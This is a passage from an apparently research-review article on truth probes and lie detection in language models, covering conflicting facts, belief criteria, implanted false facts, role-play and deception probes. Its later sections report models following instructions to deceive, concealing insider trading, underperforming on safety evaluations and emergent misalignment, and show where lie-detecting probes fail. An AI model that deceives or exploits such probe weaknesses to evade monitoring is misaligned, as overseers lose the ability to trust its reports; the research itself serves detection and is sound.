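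The researchers next tried to change which fact the conflicted model gave. In cases where it gave the fact from the second biography, they replaced the output of one attention layer with the output from the copy that had learned only the first. They also amplified the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the other answer. To see whether the results held for real people, places and events, they repeated the experiment with facts from an existing dataset, adding a false version of half of them. The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer.

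| Model | Best single layer, invented people | Best single layer, real entities | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 96% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 43% | 92% | 57% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 27% | 84% | 48% |

Both interventions were weaker for real entities in every model. The researchers attribute this to real names appearing throughout the original training text, in many contexts the researchers can't control. Fewer heads strongly supported only one of the two answers for real entities, too. In OPT-2.7B, for example, an average of 7 of the 30 selected heads did so, compared with 14 for invented people. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the paper describes comparing complete names for real entities but only the first token for invented ones, which is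 an easier test to pass.

Pham and colleagues looked for a dedicated set of heads that settles conflicts on any subject. They selected the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, which gave them between 5 and 27 heads, depending on the model. Replacing the outputs of these heads switched 3% to 29% of answers about real entities and 5% to 52% of those about invented people. The researchers take this as evidence against a universal circuit for conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the model gives whichever answer has the stronger signal.

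The evidence for this is weaker for some models than for others. In Qwen3-4B, the 24 selected heads switched 52% of answers about invented people, not far below the 59% for the best whole layer. But these heads may just retrieve universities and employers in general, so the result doesn't show that they settle conflicts either. The search could also have missed the right heads, because it considered only heads that directly raise the probability of one of the two answers, and a head that detects a conflict might raise neither. The researchers say their negative result is evidence only against a circuit that is easy to find.

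If the strongest signal determines the answer, the model resolves the conflict without registering it. The rise in entropy isn't evidence that the model registers the conflict, since a model trained on text that names each university half the time should divide its probability between them. That division would look the same if the model had failed to learn which of two universities was right. The facts aren't strictly incompatible either, because a person can attend two universities or change employers, and nothing in the biographies indicates that only one version can be correct.

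### When a probe and the answer disagree

Burns and colleagues found that probes can be slightly more accurate than a model's own answers, which led some researchers to describe models as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements more closely. They used two models that were already old at the time, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions. For each question they compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the probability from a linear probe on the last layer. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

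| Kind | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Unsure | Confident and wrong |
| "Deception" | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

A model might confidently answer yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" This counts as confabulation if the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55, and as "deception" if the probability is 0.95. The researchers put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intended anything.

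The probes were more accurate on every dataset, but by very different amounts:

| | General questions (BoolQ) | Science questions (SciQ) | Factual claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, own answers | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, own answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

On the general and science questions, confident contradictions were rare. The answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Many disagreements arose because either the probe or the answer was uncertain, and the probes' probabilities matched their accuracy much better than the answers' probabilities did. Only the factual claims produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the models' answers to those claims were barely better than guessing. The researchers used a single prompt for each dataset and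 think a better one might have changed this result considerably. The probes also made many confident errors on these claims.

The probes also learned from labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the factual claims. The probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on the general questions. Much of the gap between probe and answer therefore came from how well the model had been trained for the task, rather than from information it had but did not express in its answers.

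Neither method captured everything. Liu and colleagues combined them as

p = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_answer

and chose λ on separate examples. In four of the six combinations of model and dataset, the average was more accurate than the probe alone. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. If the answer had been a degraded copy of what the probe read, averaging them would not be expected to help. The gain suggests that the answers drew on information that the linear probe missed, and the researchers attribute most disagreements to different routes to a prediction.

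The experiments predate today's chat models, so they are poor evidence of how often such disagreements occur now. The three categories are still useful, because a probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish them. But the probe is the researchers' instrument, and the model doesn't receive its output, so a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer needn't exist as a conflict inside the model. The model could register the disagreement only if one of its components compared the information the probe uses with the answer the model was about to give, and Liu and colleagues didn't look for such a component.

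### Testing whether a model registers a conflict

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers gave models false claims followed by a question, such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?", and let them reason in writing before answering. The conflict is therefore between the prompt and what the model has learned, not between two learned facts. The researchers use "belief" to mean a representation that guides the model's response, even if the model doesn't treat it as true.

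They measured how strongly each candidate answer was represented by copying an activation into a separate run of the same model. In that run, the model continues the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the copied activation in place of the one for "x". If the continuation mentions Paris, the activation counts as representing Paris. The dominance of Paris at a given token, d₁, is the share of layers whose activations pass this test, and d₂ is the same for New York. The conflict at that token is

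c = d₁ · d₂ · (1 − |d₁ − d₂|)

The score is high only if both candidates are dominant and their dominances are about equal. With dominances of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. With 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. The researchers averaged the score over all the tokens the model generated before its answer.

A high score means that both names are active at once, which can happen without a contradiction. For example, a model comparing the populations of Paris and New York could score just as high. To test whether the model responds to the conflict, the researchers told it in some prompts to treat the user as authoritative if a conflict arose, and in others to trust its own knowledge. The table shows how often models gave the false answer in the third of cases with the least conflict and the third with the most.

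| Model | Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trust the user | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trust your own knowledge | 35% | 30% |

In both models, greater conflict went with closer adherence to the instruction, whichever instruction was given. We would expect this if the models detected the conflict and applied the rule for it. The evidence in Llama is modest (p = 0.039), but it was stronger (p = 0.003) among questions with the same level of conflict under both instructions. Gemma-3-27B always obeyed the instruction to trust the user, so the researchers couldn't test the relationship in that case.

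The correlation could also arise from the model's written reasoning. When that reasoning discusses both candidates, both are likely to be prominent, and the reasoning may be more likely to mention the instruction. The model would then be responding to a conflict it had spelled out in text, rather than to an internal signal.

To rule this out, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues raised the conflict score while keeping the written reasoning fixed. They took cases where the model had answered correctly and added activations that represented both candidate answers. The model switched to the false answer in 10.3% of cases when told to trust the user, but in only 1.4% when told to trust its own knowledge. They argue that steering alone can't explain this difference, because the intervention was the same in both groups.

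The intervention could affect the two groups differently because they started at different distances from switching, even if nothing in the model detects a conflict. Suppose the model scores Paris 1 point higher than New York when the instruction favors the user, and 4 points higher when it favors the model's own knowledge. An intervention that lowers this lead by 2 points will switch the answer only under the first instruction. A fairer comparison would match the groups on their initial lead, or check whether adding both candidates had an effect that adding New York alone did not.

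In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether models could report a candidate's strength. After 30 labeled examples, a model had to classify the dominance of Paris or New York as low, medium or high. Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time, where chance is 33%. Each predicted its own levels better than the other model's in cases where the two differed, so the reports don't depend only on the wording of the question. This is some evidence that models have access to the strength of each candidate, which a conflict detector would need, but not that they compare those strengths.

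Uncertainty may also explain behavior that looks like a response to conflict. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi (2026) gave four models evidence against their earlier answers on 12 health-science claims. How readily they changed their answers varied widely, though almost no evidence changed their answers on clearly false claims. In the two open-weight models, this variation was associated with internal uncertainty, but the relevant measure of uncertainty differed between them. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after an objection without representing that the objection contradicts it.

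Researchers could use Pham and colleagues' invented biographies to separate conflict from uncertainty. Some of the invented people would have two biographies, each naming a different university as the only one the person attended. The others would have one biography, saying that the person attended one of two universities but that it isn't known which. In both cases the model should be equally divided between two answers. If a probe could tell the groups apart for people it wasn't trained on, some internal state would differ between contradiction and ignorance. Researchers could then remove that state to test whether the model depends on it to report that its information conflicts.

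## Whether the truth signal guides answers and counts as belief

A successful probe doesn't show that a model has beliefs, contradictory or otherwise. Tree rings separate wet years from dry ones, but a tree has no beliefs about rainfall. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on denials, proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each condition as a matter of degree.

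Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can pay people to report their confidence honestly. Under one common scheme, someone who reports confidence x in a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 70% confident earns 79 cents on average by reporting 0.7, but only 70 cents by reporting 1. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can read and change every number in a model's activations, which they can't do with a person's brain.

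### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy condition if it is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain success. If an internal state is often wrong about geography but the model still answers geography questions well, calling the state a belief doesn't help explain those answers. They considered requiring only that the state be reasonable given the model's training text, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

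Probes easily meet this condition on short, settled factual statements. But researchers can check a probe's accuracy only where they already know the answer, so they can't score it on whether string theory is correct. On the statements they can check, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. High accuracy is therefore necessary but far from sufficient.

Accuracy is a less suitable test when a probe has to detect errors in the model's own answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contrasts such errors with refusals. A model's activations must contain its decision to refuse a question, because they produce that decision. The correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and the model needn't represent it. Similarly, someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no internal marker that this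 belief is false. A probe that reads a model's beliefs should score the model's sincere mistakes as true, so a probe's failure to detect those mistakes is not evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

### Coherence

Coherence requires a representation to be roughly consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the result. The representation should also extend to logical combinations, so a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that without coherence we couldn't say what the model believes. If it seemed to accept that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than seven, we would have no better reason to treat one reading as its belief than the other.

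The evidence above on coherence is mixed. A direction fitted to both affirmations and denials usually works on both, but Bürger and colleagues' detector was much less accurate on compound statements. Most of these studies also report AUROC, which can't establish coherence. For example, a probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every true sentence and 0.7 to every false one, negated or not, has a perfect AUROC of 1. But it assigns 0.7 to "Paris is in Italy" and 0.9 to "Paris is not in Italy", when the two should add up to 1.

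A model's answers can also be incoherent because of how it expresses a judgment. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) had models judge whether answers were correct, and varied which reply stood for "correct". The table shows how well the verdicts matched the right labels, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
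|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.838 |

Llama did no better than guessing when it had to say "No" to approve an answer, but did fairly well when it had to say "0". It could evidently judge many of the answers but had trouble using a negative word for a positive verdict. Contradictory outputs like these are poor evidence of contradictory beliefs. The small models that completed 5 + 8 correctly but approved a solution containing 16 are a more serious case, because they didn't use the total they could calculate when checking the solution.

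Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can classify every sentence correctly. For any probe, one can write the sentence "This probe classifies this sentence as false." The sentence is true if the probe classifies it as false, and false if the probe classifies it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. This limits what a truth detector can do in principle, but it has little bearing on whether models have beliefs. A person asked to judge "You will judge this sentence false" faces the same problem, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect accuracy for belief.

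A speaker's claims about the world should also fit their claims about their own beliefs. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 recognize this. They built sentences from 200 everyday claims such as "The side gate is closed", told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked the model whether it made sense.

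The models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, and people rank them in the same order. In another version, a teacher had asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then add a comment. Adding "but I don't believe that" is reasonable here, because Robin hasn't asserted anything about the gate. In this version, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing and not just to the words.

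Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker would say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker of each sentence might be in. The two sets of answers didn't match. In one situation, Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but believes it is open. The models predicted that Robin would say it was open, but when given Moore's sentence, they answered that its speaker might be in this same situation. Their written reasoning often applied a known rule, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

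This is a useful warning that a model can discuss belief sensibly by recalling what philosophers have written. But the experiments concern Robin's beliefs, not the model's, and they don't examine activations, so they leave open whether the model has beliefs. Zheng and colleagues also cite the philosophers Fileva and Brakel, who argue that Moore's sentences aren't always irrational, because some people can reasonably be in the position they describe. For example, a visitor to a glass skywalk may have good grounds for saying that it is safe but not quite believe it, and step back because it looks dangerous. So a speaker can have beliefs even when their other behavior doesn't match what they would assert.

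### Uniformity

The uniformity condition is that a single decoding method should work across subjects. A truth direction that pointed one way for biology and the opposite way for geography would fail, because anyone using it would need to know the subject to read it correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them that researchers could read.

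In 2024 they saw weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmed and denied statements. That evidence now looks weaker, since probes trained on both kinds of statement often find one direction that works for both. Ying and colleagues found transfer between definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical claims, which is further evidence for uniformity. Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers transfer much less well, but correctness isn't the same as belief, so this counts only weakly against a uniform belief signal.

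A truth signal can be uniform without using one direction at one layer. Poulis and colleagues found that the signal appears in later layers when a statement takes more work to check. A decoder that chose the right layer from the statement's structure could still be uniform, as long as it also worked on new kinds of statement. If researchers had to look up the layer for each kind, they would just have a collection of separate probes. The signal could also be uniform even if the model computed it in more than one way.

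### Use

A representation meets the use condition if the model uses it as a belief to determine its output. This condition most clearly distinguishes a belief from information that is merely present. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using the representation.

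Testing whether a model uses a truth signal is difficult because the expected effect depends on the task. A model instructed to deceive someone still needs to represent what is true, but it should write something false. Researchers therefore can't assume that using a truth signal will always make a model's output more truthful.

Researchers mainly intervene by adding a direction to a model's activations or by removing it, which is called ablation. Marks and Tegmark, for example, added a direction to change a model's judgments of statements about Spanish vocabulary. If the direction is (1, 0), ablation changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). Adding a direction tests whether it can change an answer, and ablation tests whether the answer depends on it. Ablation can leave an answer unchanged even when adding the direction changes it.

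Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, studied role-play in models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The models normally endorsed 3% to 6% of a set of falsehoods that people believed in 1500. When told to answer as a European scholar living in that year, they endorsed 41% to 89%, and truth probes shifted in the same direction. Ablating the truth directions shrank this increase in endorsements by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the shift in those directions caused little of the change in answers. For example, if the prompt had raised a model's endorsements from 5% to 65%, shrinking that increase by 13% would still leave them at about 57%.

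Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but this direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose the answer depends on

a = 0.1·t + 0.9·c

where t is the position along the truth direction and c is some other feature that the role-play prompt activates. If the prompt moves both t and c from −1 to +1, a probe that reads t will predict the answer perfectly. But a rises by 2 in total, and removing t lowers that rise only to 1.8, a reduction of 10%.

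In this forum post about linear probes, Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism. Ablation can also miss a signal that the model stores in several places. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) searched four models for directions associated with words such as "truth", "lie" and "wrong", and found 6,310 in one Qwen model. The association doesn't show whether a direction contributes to a true–false verdict, opposes it or has no effect. But if even a few of these directions carry the same information as the ones Ghosh removed, the answers could depend on truth more than the ablation suggests. Removing all linear information about truth, for example with LEACE, would be a better test.

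Role-play is also an unusual case. To answer as a scholar of 1500, a model needs to work out what such a person would say, and whether the statement is true matters little. A model with beliefs might therefore ignore them here. The experiment shows that a probe's readings can shift along with the answers even when the directions it reads have little influence on them, but not that the truth signal lacks influence when a model isn't playing a role. To test that, researchers could remove the same directions without a role-play prompt and see whether ordinary factual answers get worse. Ying and colleagues' steering experiments on factual questions had only small effects, but they added directions instead of removing them.

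### Whether activations contain more than the answers

If models often failed to use their truth signal, their activations should reveal correct answers that the models don't give. Armstrong and colleagues initially reported that this happened often. They used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers along that direction. They compared this method with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, their method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate on questions about school science and other subjects. On TruthfulQA, the models' most probable answers were right 29% to 40% of the time, while the answers chosen using the direction were right 72% to 81% of the time.

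The comparison gives the direction an advantage, because it was fitted to 50 labeled examples and the models' probabilities weren't. The probability of an answer also depends on how common its wording is, and TruthfulQA's questions have popular wrong answers. The paper's October 2026 revision has a much more skeptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

Other recent results suggest that the gap is usually small. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations predicted whether an answer was correct only 2.4 percentage points better than prompt features such as the question's subject and difficulty. On obscure questions, they did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the models'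 outputs. AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, and by no more than 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed. These gains were statistically reliable, but the output-based detector was already nearly perfect on the identifier task, which left little room for improvement.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports an exception. It asked language models to estimate economic statistics and trained linear models on their activations, using a few dozen labeled examples. The linear models' estimates were often better than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. A precise number may be harder to put into words than a verdict of true or false, so the activations could contain useful information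 about it that is missing from the written answer.

We would expect a small gap if models use their truth signal, but a small gap doesn't show that they do. In Ghosh's experiment, probes and answers agreed closely even though the answers hardly depended on the probed directions. The probes and answers may both reflect the same earlier computation.

### Whose belief a probe reads

When a model plays a character, a truth probe could be detecting what the model represents as true, what the character would believe or what the text implies. The post *still no lie detector for llms* argues that clever prompting alone can't settle what a model really thinks, because the model can use anything in the prompt when it responds. The same problem applies to probes, since the prompt also affects activations. In the movie-review experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an unsupervised probe predicted the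 opinion of a character called Alice. Schouten and colleagues found that earlier premises changed truth scores.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed with others on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that the luminiferous ether transmits light. In tests of Llama-3.3-70B with 15 characters, role-play prompts raised the probe's scores for the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones in every case. This agrees with Ghosh's finding that probes follow the character. But the shift was small, and the scores for the two kinds of falsehood stayed close. The researchers conclude that role-play mostly changes what a model says, not what it represents as true.

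They also trained models in three ways. One set learned from 300 answers written in character. Another went through Open Character Training, a longer process that also teaches a character's worldview. The third learned from harmful examples such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then put a false claim in the model's mouth and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. In the table, a probe score of 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones:

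| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in probe score | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The first two concern a character's beliefs. In the last, the probe score is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the percentages cover a wider range of topics. Still, Open Character Training made a model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. The probe score therefore only loosely indicates how committed a model is to a claim. Within a single character, the correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21.

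The scores also need careful interpretation. Training on answers in character raised the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they started at about 0.38, already well above the average false statement. The most likely reason is that they are plausible, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, similarly conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

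### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues measured belief by how a model uses a claim as well as how it represents the claim. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A deeply held belief should affect related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also survive challenges, and the model's activations for it should resemble those for genuine knowledge.

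Convincing prompts and training on invented documents both made the model use most of the false facts in related tasks. With either method, an ordinary truth probe tended to classify the false claims as true and the corresponding true ones as false. But the prompted model often gave up the false claim when another model argued against it, or when the researchers told the prompted model that it had just been trained on something false. The model trained on documents usually kept the claim in the same situations, except for some of the most absurd claims. An ordinary probe can therefore classify a claim as true even if the model will abandon it when challenged, which suggests that the probe partly detects what the current text asserts.

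This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompts barely move truth probes, but the prompts differed. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts written to convince the model that the claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues told the model to be someone who would have believed it. A model may represent "this is true" and "this person thinks it's true" differently, as a reader does. This explanation is tentative because the two teams also measured the probes' responses differently.

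Slocum and colleagues then tried to train a probe to detect implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B, included 20 other facts that they hadn't implanted, and tested the probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it failed to detect all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detecting a false fact also wouldn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

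Some implanted beliefs were incoherent. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Longer reasoning did little to make Qwen3-32B abandon implanted claims. In one case, the model noticed that the implanted temperature for baking cakes, 450°F, conflicted with the common advice of 350°F. It considered both and still wrongly chose 450°F.

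### A book whose pages disagree

Cases like the inverse cube law raise the question of whether there is any fact about what the model "really" believes. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told *MIT Technology Review* in January 2026 that a model that contradicts itself is like a book whose pages disagree, and that there is no point in asking which page the book believes. The comparison has some support from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs at all unless those beliefs largely fit together.

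In Anthropic's report on the banana experiment, Kamath and colleagues compared how Claude accepts a true statement with how it rejects a false one, and found that different attention heads were involved. They did not compare stating a banana's color with judging a statement about it, so the report does not fully support the article's description, in which one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the judgment that "Bananas are yellow" is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues' work on arithmetic is better evidence for that description, because they found that small models calculate a sum and check one in different layers.

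But people also have contradictory beliefs without noticing, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point in arguing that coherence comes in degrees, and that a model's representation needs only enough of it for talk of belief to be useful. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once.

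Lewis's fragments are a better comparison for a language model than the pages of a book, because what is on one page can't change what is on another. When Lewis put his three beliefs together, he revised them and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest. In a model, information from one part can also change what another part does, if it arrives in time. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed this by moving the result of a sum from a late layer to an early one.

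## What this means for detecting falsehood

At best, a truth probe detects what a model represents as true. This can differ from what is true and from what the model writes, so a probe's usefulness depends on the kind of falsehood someone wants to catch.

### Falsehoods, errors and lies

A false statement is false whoever makes it and whatever they believe. An error is a false statement that the speaker represents as true. A lie, as most researchers in this field use the word, is an assertion that the speaker represents as false. The table shows what a perfect truth probe would do in four cases:

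| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model lie? | Does the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes "Paris is in Italy", which the model represents as false | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model represents Sydney as Australia's capital and says so | Yes | No | No |
| The model represents Canberra as the capital but tells a tourist that it is Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model represents Sydney as the capital, wants to mislead the tourist and says Canberra | No | Yes | Yes |

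Detecting false statements that a model represents as true requires outside evidence or a measure of the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty measure can help only when the model's confidence is low.

Real probes are also trained on only some kinds of falsehood. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to a question it can answer is lying about itself, and a training set of statements about cities contains no examples of this.

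Researchers need independent evidence of what a model believes before they can label its statements as lies. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest, took its definition of lying from Liars' Bench, a test set that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Under this definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and its consistent answers in other contexts, including ones without pressure to lie, show what it believes. The research group EleutherAI, which took part in the contest, objects that the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. One reply that would mislead nobody still counts as a lie under the definition. In it, the model says that it will give a deceptive answer and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

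### Training on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to develop the probe that most later work on lie detection uses for comparison. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses their training design and gives examples. An instruction tells the model either that it is honest or that it is deceptive. The user then asks for a fact, and the researchers supply the start of a true answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The same partial answer follows both instructions, and it leaves off the last five words so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

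Because the words of the answer are identical, this probe learns a difference in the model's instructions, not between true and false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues interpret what the probe learns as an intention to deceive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold was meant to be set so that 1% of replies had an average score above it, but the code set it so that 1% of individual tokens scored above it. Correcting this lowered the share of lies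 caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Short replies could cause such an error. Suppose 98 honest replies have 500 low-scoring tokens each, and two more have five high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.02% of all tokens but appear in 2% of the replies, so a threshold based on tokens would be too low. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also reports reproducing the original results with a probe at layer 22 of the same model.

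Natarajan and colleagues trained this kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, where its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game that requires the model to mislead someone, but 0.374 on a test where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly. Probes trained directly on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so in those nine the activations did differ between deceptive and honest replies.

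The researchers also tried 57 other pairs of instructions. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each test set raised it to 0.797. The last figure is an upper limit because they picked those pairs after seeing the test results. They argue that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. They also cite earlier findings that these probes often flag fiction and role-play, as one would expect if a probe responds to any instruction to depart from fact.

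### When the lie comes earlier in a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether a truth direction works in dialogue. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant asserting the statement. They also made longer versions that continued with small talk. Although they call any falsehood a "lie", they wrote all the replies themselves, so the study concerns the truth of text given to a model, not a model's own lies.

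One study trained probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, and tested each on a topic left out of its training. Probes trained on single statements or on one short format worked quite well on short conversations but very poorly on longer ones.

The researchers suspected that at the last token the model no longer attended much to the lie, so they ended every conversation with a fixed instruction to consider whether it contained truth or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly for every format, but transfer between some short formats became slightly worse. A phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending.

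The failure may therefore reflect where the probe reads rather than what the model represents. A probe that reads the end of each assistant reply, or averages over all its tokens, wouldn't depend on the small talk that follows. The remedy is also limited in practice because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, like Bürger and colleagues, centered each group of activations on its own average.

### Answers that flip under instruction

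Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three instructions. One told the model to be truthful, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows how often some of the models labeled affirmative statements correctly:

| Model | Neutral instruction | Deceptive instruction |
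|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

Mistral mostly ignored deceptive instructions, although Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B mostly complied, and linear probes could predict their coming answers under every instruction, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the model keeps its factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer.

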